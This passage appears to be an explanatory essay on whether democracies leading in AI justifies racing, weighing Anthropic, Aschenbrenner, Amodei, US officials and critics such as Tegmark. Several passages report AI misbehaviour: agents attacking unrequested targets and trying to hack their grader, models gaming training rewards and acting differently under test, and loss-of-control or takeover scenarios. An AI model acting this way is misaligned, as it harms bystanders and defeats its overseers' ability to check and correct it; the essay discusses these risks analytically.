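# Does It Matter Which Country Leads in AI? The Argument for Democratic Leadership

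## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies in the United States and China build AI models that write software, carry out research and work through long tasks with little supervision. Leaders of several of these companies accept that the technology could lead to catastrophe but continue to make it more capable. One reason they often give is that if they stopped, someone else would continue, and might answer to an authoritarian government.

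The argument is that powerful AI is coming, someone will build it first, and it would be better for a democracy to do so than an authoritarian state. On this view, a developer in a democracy therefore does good by advancing AI capabilities, even though the work carries risks.

Companies and officials both make this case. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, writes in its policy essay *2028* (2026), "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, has argued similarly. It also cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Some proponents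 add a plan for using the lead, such as the "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies bargains with other states from a position of strength.

### Four claims in one

The short form runs together four claims, any of which could be false while the others are true:

1. The advance changes which country leads.
2. Leading gives lasting power.
3. Democracies would use that power better than an authoritarian state would.
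4. The gain outweighs any danger the advance adds.

An "advance" here is a step that lets the most capable models do more than before. Advances come from frontier developers, the companies or state projects whose models are among the most capable in the world. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's act on frontier AI, instead defines the term by computing power. In AGORA's copy, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A fixed threshold is easier to check than a model's rank, but it can become outdated as models advance, so the act also requires a state department to review the definition every year.

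An advance by one company may not change which country leads. If Anthropic released nothing for a year while OpenAI and Google carried on, the United States would probably still be in front. An advance can even help the rival country, because its labs can train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. The claim that an advance changes who leads also assumes that both countries are pursuing the same goal. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want AI working in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not aiming at AGI. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI, so the assumption may hold for those companies but not for the Chinese state.

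The claim about lasting power has a strong version and a weaker one. In the strong version, the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a superiority "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubt the claim, describe the reasoning behind it. AGI could do most or all human labour. Large groups of AGI systems working together would then speed up economic growth and technical progress, and a country far ahead in both would turn that lead into military superiority. If the systems also improve AI itself, each improvement speeds up the next (an "intelligence explosion"), and a small head start could become an enormous one.

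Anthropic argues for the weaker version. It warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest in which advantages compound: more chips lead to better research, better models win more customers and allies, and those allies strengthen the coalition that sets the rules. This claim is easier to believe than one about world domination, but it also lowers the stakes, since a country that falls behind in a continuing contest can catch up later.

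The claim that democracies would use power better requires democratic governments only to be less dangerous than the alternative, not to be good. It has to hold for whoever governs when the powerful systems arrive. The main reason offered for it is Anthropic's worry that AI could remove a limit on repression. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch, arrest and punish others, and those people can refuse.

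The last claim weighs the gain against the danger, which requires two more terms, alignment and loss of control. Alignment, roughly as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it, means that an AI system acts as its users or designers intend. Those intentions need not be decent, so a surveillance system that does exactly what the secret police ask of it is perfectly aligned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Such a scenario might involve one system or many, and the cause might be an accident or someone's deliberate release of a highly autonomous system.

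The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of control under malfunctions, separately from malicious use. Who builds a system first affects who can misuse it, but the builder's country may matter much less if the builder cannot control the system.

Proponents also cite benefits such as cures for disease, or better alignment research once there are stronger models to study. These may be good reasons for anyone in any country to build AI, but they don't show that a democracy has to build it first.

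Doubts about the separate claims compound. Someone might see a 50% chance that an advance changes who leads, a 50% chance that leading then gives lasting power, and a 50% chance that a democracy would use that power better. The chance that all three are true is then one in eight. Whether that is enough depends on how high the stakes are and how large the added danger is.

People who see the danger can still feel that they have no choice but to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two countries score 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do, and that if only one races, it scores 4 and the other 0. The order of these scores matters more than their exact values. Each country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival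 races. So both race and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. The dilemma disappears if a race between two reckless competitors is worse for a country than letting the other side go ahead alone.

### Why the United States and China

The argument doesn't mention China and would apply to any authoritarian state with a strong AI industry, but China is the only one with an industry near the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated this spring that a leading Chinese model was about eight months behind. Other democracies matter mostly as suppliers. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make the advanced chips that provide the "compute"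 (computing power) for training and running models, or the machines that make those chips.

Few companies can compete because of the money required. Four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. The best-scoring models from six of the main developers had the following scores at the end of October.

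| Developer | Country | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 |

Anthropic and OpenAI held all of the first five places, so the order at the top is fairly clear, but the distances between models are less certain. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai make open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter (Moonshot had yet to publish those of K3.1 Pro). On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points. When Artificial Analysis changed the mix of tests and relied more on private ones, the gap became 12 points. On one coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model.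 Positions also change quickly. K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. In China, dozens of firms build models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul suggests that no single Chinese company may ever overtake the Americans on every measure, and that different firms may pull ahead in different areas, as ByteDance has done in video. If so, there might never be one identifiable event in which China takes the lead,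 which makes it harder to say what an American advance has prevented.

### What "nationality" stands for

Calling a model American or Chinese can mean at least three things. The label can refer to the government with legal power over the model's developer, the way that company works, or the culture and values the model learned in training.

Anthropic is referring to legal power when it describes Chinese labs as being under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Chinese Communist Party. American developers are also subject to government power. The California act requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and it requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so the act restrains companies far more than it restrains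 the federal government.

A company's practices can go well beyond what the law requires or fall well short of it. California's legislature noted that the major developers were voluntarily writing and publishing safety frameworks before the act required any. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. That figure does not show that Chinese law or the Party caused the labs' behavior, and a Chinese lab could start publishing results without a change of government.

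Values trained into a model are the hardest of the three to define. Anthropic looks forward to a world whose best systems "are shaped by democratic values". The US government worries about the reverse. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the centre's tasks include assessing "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI systems. CAISI is also charged with advancing American leadership in AI, so it has a stake in what it finds.

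The three meanings often point to different countries. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family, as Chan told the House committee. Airbnb is American and subject to American law, but Qwen got whatever values it has from training in China. Distillation produces the reverse, a model under Chinese jurisdiction trained partly on the outputs of American models.

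So evidence about one meaning does not automatically apply to another. The claim that democracies would use power better is mainly about governments. The danger an advance adds depends heavily on how carefully the company works. A model's values matter most when neither its maker nor its maker's government can supervise the people using it, as happens with open weights.

### National interest and the good of the world

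"We should lead" may mean that leading is good for our country or that it is good for everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish these claims. They define the case for racing as an appeal to national self-interest. A moral case that gives weight to people everywhere needs the further premise that the world would be much better off if our country won.

The national version of the argument hardly needs the claim that democracies would use power better. Any government, democratic or not, has reason to keep a rival from gaining power over it. Chinese officials can make the same argument about China's rivals, and the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, came close to doing so in September 2026. Chen warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten the country's political security, ABC News reported, and cited Claude and GPT as examples of models that make it easier to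 find and exploit weaknesses in software.

For the world as a whole, one country's power over another is good only if that country uses it better than the other would have, so here the argument depends mostly on the comparison between democracies and authoritarian states. The risks also look different globally. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people, so an accident that killed people everywhere would mostly kill people outside the United States. A gamble that seems reasonable in Washington could seem reckless in Nairobi or Jakarta, where people would run the same risk for a much smaller share of the advantage.

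A country's lead in AI could also do more good for the world than for the country itself. The country might spend heavily to stay ahead and share its safety methods and medical discoveries with everyone.

Developers also have a commercial interest. Anthropic's essay cites "risks to humanity" and American national security, but it recommends tighter chip controls and penalties for distillation, which would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI has cited the race with China in arguing against rules on the use of copyrighted material. A commercial interest doesn't make either company wrong, but it does make their statements weak evidence for any of the four claims.

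## The case for keeping democracies in the lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published one of the fullest versions of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he argues that a country with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest humans, could dominate any country without it.

Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers, working day and night, to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He cites the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in and roughly equal in numbers to the American-led coalition. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000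 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and could even overcome nuclear weapons, for example by locating the submarines that carry them.

The coalition won with equipment and trained crews it already had, whereas a country with a better AI model would still have to turn its designs into weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that robots could build the factories, and that superhuman hacking could shut down an enemy's forces with little new hardware. He also thinks a lead of a few months might be enough, but only if AI systems improve themselves very quickly.

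Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever. Coups and uprisings have ended dictatorships, but a robotic army and police force that always obeyed one leader would make both nearly impossible. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants societies to stay free to experiment and correct their mistakes. His argument doesn't depend on American values being better.

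A lead would also help with safety. Aschenbrenner expects that developers may need to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control what they are building. They could use part of a two-year lead to do this, but if the lead were only two months, fear of China would almost certainly push them on. He has little hope for a treaty, because if a few months can decide everything, each side gains too much by cheating. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

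That promise fits badly with his fear of permanent dictatorship. It might protect the rest of the world, but it would leave the Chinese Communist Party free to use AI against China's own citizens.

### The entente strategy

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more ambitious plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024 that is mostly about the good AI could do. Amodei expects AI to improve health almost everywhere, but sees no strong reason to think that it will favour democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. His "current guess" at a solution is the entente strategy, which he credits to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research institute. It has five steps:

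1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips and the other things needed to build powerful AI.
2. The coalition scales up its AI quickly.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them.
4. It uses AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offers AI's benefits to states that support its strategy of promoting democracy (the "carrot").
5. As more states join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain.

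Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The coalition's advantage might be temporary, but he hopes it could last and lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Amodei's plan demands more of China's leaders than Aschenbrenner's does. He wants democracies to provide information and AI services that autocracies can't block, and hopes that this will gradually turn the whole world towards democracy. This bargain might end the Party's rule, so the Party would presumably accept it only if refusing looked even worse. The plan therefore depends more on coercion than the comparison with Atoms for Peace suggests.

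China's government has shown no interest so far. In September 2026 Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry dismissed his plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But nothing in the strategy implies that China would accept while it is only months behind.

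In June 2026 Amodei described the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, help each other approve new medicines faster, and defend each other with AI. Every member would also have to reject AI-powered repression and have safeguards against it at home. Less democratic states could join if they met these standards, and each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. That authority could conflict with the rules on repression if a member broke them and then claimed that the others had no right to interfere.

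Support for a coalition also comes from outside the AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. In its financial model, a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than doubled electricity prices would. If so, allies could help a great deal just by providing power and building sites sooner.

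### Anthropic's two scenarios

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei lists four tools that could help someone seize or keep power: swarms of autonomous weapons, surveillance of all communications, personalised propaganda, and expert advice on strategy. He worries most that China's government might abuse them, because the country combines strong AI, autocratic rule and high-tech surveillance. He ranks democracies second and also lists AI companies, including his own.

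Amodei also considers whether rival powers could balance each other. Defending against AI weapons would take AI of similar strength, so a balance would require that nobody got too far ahead, but a leader whose AI was building better AI might pull away. Even a stable balance wouldn't satisfy Amodei, since each power could still repress its own people.

Anthropic's *2028* essay, from May, describes two scenarios based on these worries. In the good one, Washington stops Chinese labs from getting American chips through smuggling or foreign data centres, and from distilling American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, while Chinese companies sell to a small group of autocracies. Democracies use their models to find and fix weaknesses in their software, and the United States has more leverage over Beijing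 on trade and AI governance.

In the bad scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes in its controls open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster in its economy, army and cyber operations. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI that is good enough for customers around the world, which gives the Chinese Communist Party influence over those markets.

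Anthropic warns in its introduction that China could overtake America, but in the detailed version of the bad scenario, Chinese models are still slightly weaker than American ones. They trail by a few months, which is not far from the seven or eight months that Epoch AI and CAISI estimate today. So the bad scenario looks much like the present, but with more powerful and more widely used AI.

The essay's three recommendations are to tighten chip controls, restrict distillation and promote exports of American AI. None of them involves American developers advancing capabilities faster. A reader could accept all three and still think a particular advance was too dangerous to make.

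Anthropic gives four main reasons to prefer the good scenario.

**Repression.** The worry is that AI could replace human enforcers. The Party already uses facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring in Xinjiang, and exports such technology to other autocrats. This is the best documented of the four reasons, but a lead may do little about it. Even in Anthropic's good scenario, China reaches 2028's capabilities in 2029 or 2030, so the lead would only delay automated repression there by a year or two unless democracies did something else with it. Chip controls might help more by limiting how much AI the Party can run, though watching people may not require the world's best models.

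Anthropic thinks that a government could put a new AI capability into military use "in weeks, not years". The claim is most plausible for hacking, which needs little new equipment. In April 2026, the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks. The following month, Anthropic reported that Firefox's developers had used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the bugs. The claim needs more support for drones, because a better model doesn't help much until someone has built enough drones.

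Anthropic expects the political systems that produce the most advanced AI to shape the norms for using it, mostly because better models win customers and allies. But it warns that China could win customers with cheaper, weaker models. If that is right, influence over those norms depends on price and availability as well as model quality.

When rivals are close together, companies feel more pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments are reluctant to regulate. Anthropic therefore thinks a large American lead over China would make developers in both countries more careful. But that lead would not end the race among American developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer to each other than either is to China. Amodei argues that democracies can control this race with industry standards and laws, but a lead over China would not create those by itself.

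Anthropic's conclusions are milder than its comparison of the two scenarios might suggest. It sees no finish line, so it doesn't promise a final victory. It considers some risks shared and supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts, though it expects those talks to go best while America has a large lead.

### Misuse and accidents

The case for a democratic lead combines worries about accidents and misuse. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that projects associated with the Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoid those risks, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026) quotes this passage in *The Race to What?* to criticise it.

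Everyone may suffer if Chinese developers lose control of a powerful AI system, and if they keep control, the Chinese Communist Party decides how to use it.

The misuse argument assumes that alignment works, so it would apply even if Chinese developers were the most careful in the world. It depends on how the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI, compared with how an American government would.

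The accident argument depends on whether Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, not on the Party's intentions. It would apply equally to a reckless company in California. If American developers were just as likely to lose control of their AI systems, the argument would give no reason to prefer an American lead.

The overall case is more robust because refuting one of these arguments does not refute the other. Someone who trusts Chinese engineers may still fear the Party, and someone who thinks the two governments would behave similarly may still worry about poor safety practices.

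But the two arguments can support opposite policies. Suppose American researchers found a reliable way to align very powerful systems. Sharing it with Chinese labs would make an accident less likely but would also help the Chinese Communist Party build surveillance systems and weapons that do what it wants. Someone worried mainly about accidents should probably favor sharing the method, while someone worried mainly about misuse might want to keep it secret.

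Amodei's own essay weakens the contrast between careless Chinese and careful American developers. He describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese labs may still be worse, and Anthropic cites their thinner safety testing as evidence, but American companies are not preventing all such incidents.

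Bauschard finds a related inconsistency. Amodei warns that AI might escape human control when he writes about it in general, but when he writes about China, he assumes that AI will stay under the control of whichever country has it. Amodei can reply that he is considering two possibilities, and his sentence about China does cover both. But the same two possibilities exist for an American lead, so a fair comparison has to include the possibility that the United States loses control of its AI.

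### The US government's version

The US government agrees that America must stay ahead but draws different conclusions. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he told an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that if China wins, "there is no day after tomorrow", and that if it pulled away, "nothing else would matter".

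Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead. But he considers it one of several great dangers, along with loss of control over AI, terrorism and mass unemployment, and he wants to use part of America's lead to reduce the others. It is hard to justify giving up any of the lead for the sake of caution if nothing else matters once China is ahead.

Officials also use the race to argue against restraint at home. According to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), President Donald Trump has issued warnings similar to Bessent's, aimed largely at people who want to limit data centres or slow AI development. Leavy (2026) turns the same reasoning against Anthropic in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, citing Trump's posts about the race to attack Amodei's proposal to slow down.

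The government and Anthropic also differ over exports. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes the goal of "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", the combination of chips, models and software that customers need to use AI. Anthropic supports such exports to friendly countries, but Amodei objects when people use that goal to justify selling chips to China. In January he compared that to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the casings. In June he criticised treating AI as a matter of trade policy at all, because he expects it to become the main source of military and economic power.

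The closest thing to the entente in official policy is Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on secure supplies of minerals, chips, computing power and AI models. It had 24 signatories when Brookings published *Middle power AI agency*, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The EU joined in late June 2026, after France had at first opposed it. Brookings attributes Japan and South Korea's earlier decisions to join partly to the lack of an alternative, while suspicion of the United States was growing quickly. Amodei's coalition is supposed to attract members through shared values and benefits, but countries that join for lack of an alternative may leave once they have one.

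### A lead in what?

Bauschard's main objection is that people who argue for a lead rarely explain what they mean by it. A country can be ahead in the quality of its models, in cyberattack or cyberdefence, in robots, or in getting AI into factories and schools, and a different country may lead in each. Bauschard asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether it will last beyond the next model release. A Chinese model that ranks one place higher on a leaderboard might not matter much, but a Chinese system that could attack American infrastructure undetected would matter a great deal.

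The objection applies to some versions of the case more than others.

| Version | Lead in what | Size of lead | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness (2024) | Superintelligence | About two years | Time for safety work, then a deal with China |
| Amodei (2024) | Powerful AI | "Clear", perhaps temporary | Military superiority and bargaining |
| Anthropic (2026) | Mainly the best models, but also adoption and worldwide sales | 12 to 24 months | Setting rules, deterrence and leverage over China |
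| Bessent (2026) | AI in general | Not stated | Keeping China from pulling away |

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic specify the size and purpose of the lead, but they don't establish how much power a lead of a given length would produce. Aschenbrenner relies on the Gulf War, where the technological gap was 20 to 30 years. In June, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from World War II. Anthropic's target is a lead of one to two years, and nobody has shown whether that would be enough to produce a similar advantage.

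Bauschard also points out that drones require minerals, factories, energy and trained people as well as software. A country could have the best models and still lose to one that manufactures more. Aschenbrenner expects AI to remove this limit by automating industry, so their disagreement is partly about how fast AI can change the physical economy.

Bauschard nevertheless agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues. He wants democracies to be strong enough to deter attacks and defend themselves, which might require only rough equality with China, or less in some areas. Amodei wants a clear lead because he thinks rough equality could end suddenly if one side's AI began improving itself. If that kind of runaway improvement is unlikely, Bauschard's more modest goal looks sufficient.

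### Companies with something to gain

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Because Anthropic sells AI to the American military, it benefits when people believe that America's safety depends on AI.

Profit alone doesn't easily explain some of Anthropic's choices. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities in China or other restricted regions. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the US Senate, said it was the only frontier company to do this. Anthropic presumably loses some customers because of the ban, though the ban may also protect its models from distillation. Amodei has also asked for a law that would let the government block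 the release of dangerous models, which could include Anthropic's own. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) criticises Amodei's plan for a coalition but calls the case for giving the government this power important.

Companies that oppose chip controls also have money at stake, since chipmakers would earn more if they could sell to China.

People who don't run AI companies have made related arguments. Zelikow (2024), writing with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny, asked what would happen if enemies with powerful AI took America and its friends by surprise. They warned that many Americans were complacent about their lead, because skill in building AI was already widespread and computing power might be the only real difference. They have some ties to the industry, since Schmidt used to run Google and Amodei thanks Cuéllar and Matheny for comments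 on his June essay, but their argument doesn't rely on trusting an AI company.

The accident argument depends more on such trust, because it assumes that American developers are careful, and outsiders know far less than the developers do about whether that is true. Amodei has proposed that frontier companies give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and has committed Anthropic to doing so. If the evaluators can publish what they find, people will have less need to take the companies' word.

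## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

The entente strategy assumes that whoever builds powerful AI will be able to control it. In October 2024 Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, attacked that assumption in *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*.

Tegmark contrasts an arms race with what he calls a suicide race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. In a suicide race, both sides lose massively as soon as either one crosses the finish line. He gives four steps for thinking that a race to AGI is the second kind:

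1. If democracies scale up AI as fast as they can, China will almost certainly do the same.
2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety.
3. Researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
4. So whoever builds it first will probably lose control of it, and people in every country will suffer the result.

If Tegmark is right, it hardly matters which country leads. His argument depends mostly on the claim that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He argues that companies mostly train models not to say harmful things, which is different from training them not to have harmful goals. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and thinks that research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He says a company with a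 good plan would have no reason to hide it, because even if it lost the race, it would want the winner's AGI to be under control.

Newer evidence gives Tegmark some support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites AI systems that knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training, and frontier models that can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. So control is imperfect today. But Tegmark's claim is about which of two things will happen first, and nobody knows when either will happen.

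Tegmark would still go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable systems that do specific jobs. He would make AGI wait until its developers could quantify the risk, as designers of nuclear reactors do. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such rules out of self-interest, just as each regulates medicines. The comparison is imperfect, because an unsafe medicine gives a country no military advantage. A government that believed it could control AGI and gain military power from it would have a reason to skip the rules.

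### Why the reasons for racing are also reasons not to

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that they think the case for racing needs. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, understand this, and care above all about their own survival. Without taking a position on how likely loss of control is, the paper argues that if both assumptions are true, a racing country would have to get past three dangers.

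The first is war. A military advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it defeats nuclear deterrence, since otherwise the weaker side could still destroy the stronger side's cities. China or Russia would therefore see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its own survival. Either country might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, gambling that the war would stay limited.

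Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race. The United States might hide its project, but the buildings, electricity use and researchers would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off attacking because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal the research, the United States won't get far ahead, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

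A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. A system able to defeat the armed forces of the great powers could also defeat those of the country that built it, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing to an enemy, or worse. This is hard to dispute. Katzke and Futerman also argue that if AI can give a country a decisive advantage, losing control is more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to copy it or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast improvement. Methods that control one generation of AI might then fail on a much stronger one that arrived soon afterwards. This inference is weaker, because it shows that fast improvement makes control harder but not how hard control was to begin with.

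Even a country that kept control of the system would face a danger at home, because the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational government might race anyway, and give an example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. Suppose also that the American government considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. Building then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back, so the government builds.

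In the same example, holding back would be safer for the rest of the world. If China were also 90% likely to keep control, the chance that somebody lost control would be 2% (a tenth of 20%) if the United States held back, compared with 10% if it went ahead. If inspections under an agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence from 20% to below 10%, holding back would be better for the United States even by its own selfish standard. This fits Katzke and Futerman's view that inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

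### Risks that alignment would not remove

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant four assumptions used to justify racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors don't gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. They argue that even then, racing would be against a country's own interest. Later they question whether the advantage is real and whether rivals are bound to race.

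Their main argument is that a race increases several catastrophic risks at once. They list five:

- Misaligned AGI takes power.
- People who control an aligned AGI use it to dominate others.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes weaken one institution after another until society breaks down.
- People gradually hand decisions over to AI until they can no longer take them back, even though each system does what its users want.

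Solving alignment directly removes only the first of these problems. Solving the others also requires laws, treaties and stronger institutions, which take time to build. A race leaves less time to build them because it brings the technology sooner without speeding up legislation or diplomacy.

Racing would also weaken the safety research that racers rely on. Much of this research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and these tests are of little use if a developer is too worried about falling behind to stop when a model fails. And if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one arrives.

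That arithmetic helps answer a common argument for speed, which is that alignment researchers need stronger models to study and to help with their work. They may well need them, but a developer that spends twelve months with a model instead of six should get more safety work out of it, whether people or AI systems do the work. Speed would help only if the race also brought in enough extra money and computing power for safety to make up for the lost months, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competitors to spend the extra resources on capabilities.

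### Overtaken, at war or out of control

In a paper written with Matthew Rendall in October 2026, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare an AI race with earlier arms races. They argue that, like those races, an AI race could cause a war or let a rival overtake the country that started it. It also carries a new risk, that AI escapes human control altogether.

The warning about being overtaken is the weakest of the three. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States, but a country that doesn't race can also fall behind. The warning is a reason not to race only if racing makes the rival try harder. Rendall and colleagues think it would, and they think China might feel compelled to join a race it has not yet entered.

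They describe several routes to war besides a deliberate attack on a rival's AI programme. Racing would speed up the automation of warfare and give leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might let AI make launch decisions, much as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system partly automated retaliation. Because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, two countries could each believe that they would win a war.

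Loss of control is a shared risk, so everyone's safety may depend on the least careful developer. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. If several countries reasoned this way, the total risk would be higher than the risk any one of them had accepted.

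Rendall and colleagues want countries to share solutions to alignment, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a good alignment method also helps a government that wants to misuse AI, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

### Would a rival really attack?

All three papers pose the same dilemma for supporters of racing. If AI can't give one country a decisive advantage, there is much less to gain from winning the race. If it can, it is also powerful enough to cause a disaster if people lose control of it, and rivals have a reason to attack before the system is ready.

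How much this dilemma should worry a government depends partly on whether a rival would start a preventive war, which means attacking now to stop an enemy from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that countries would sabotage or even bomb a rival's project rather than let it dominate them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks this prediction into three parts and gives a rough probability for each:

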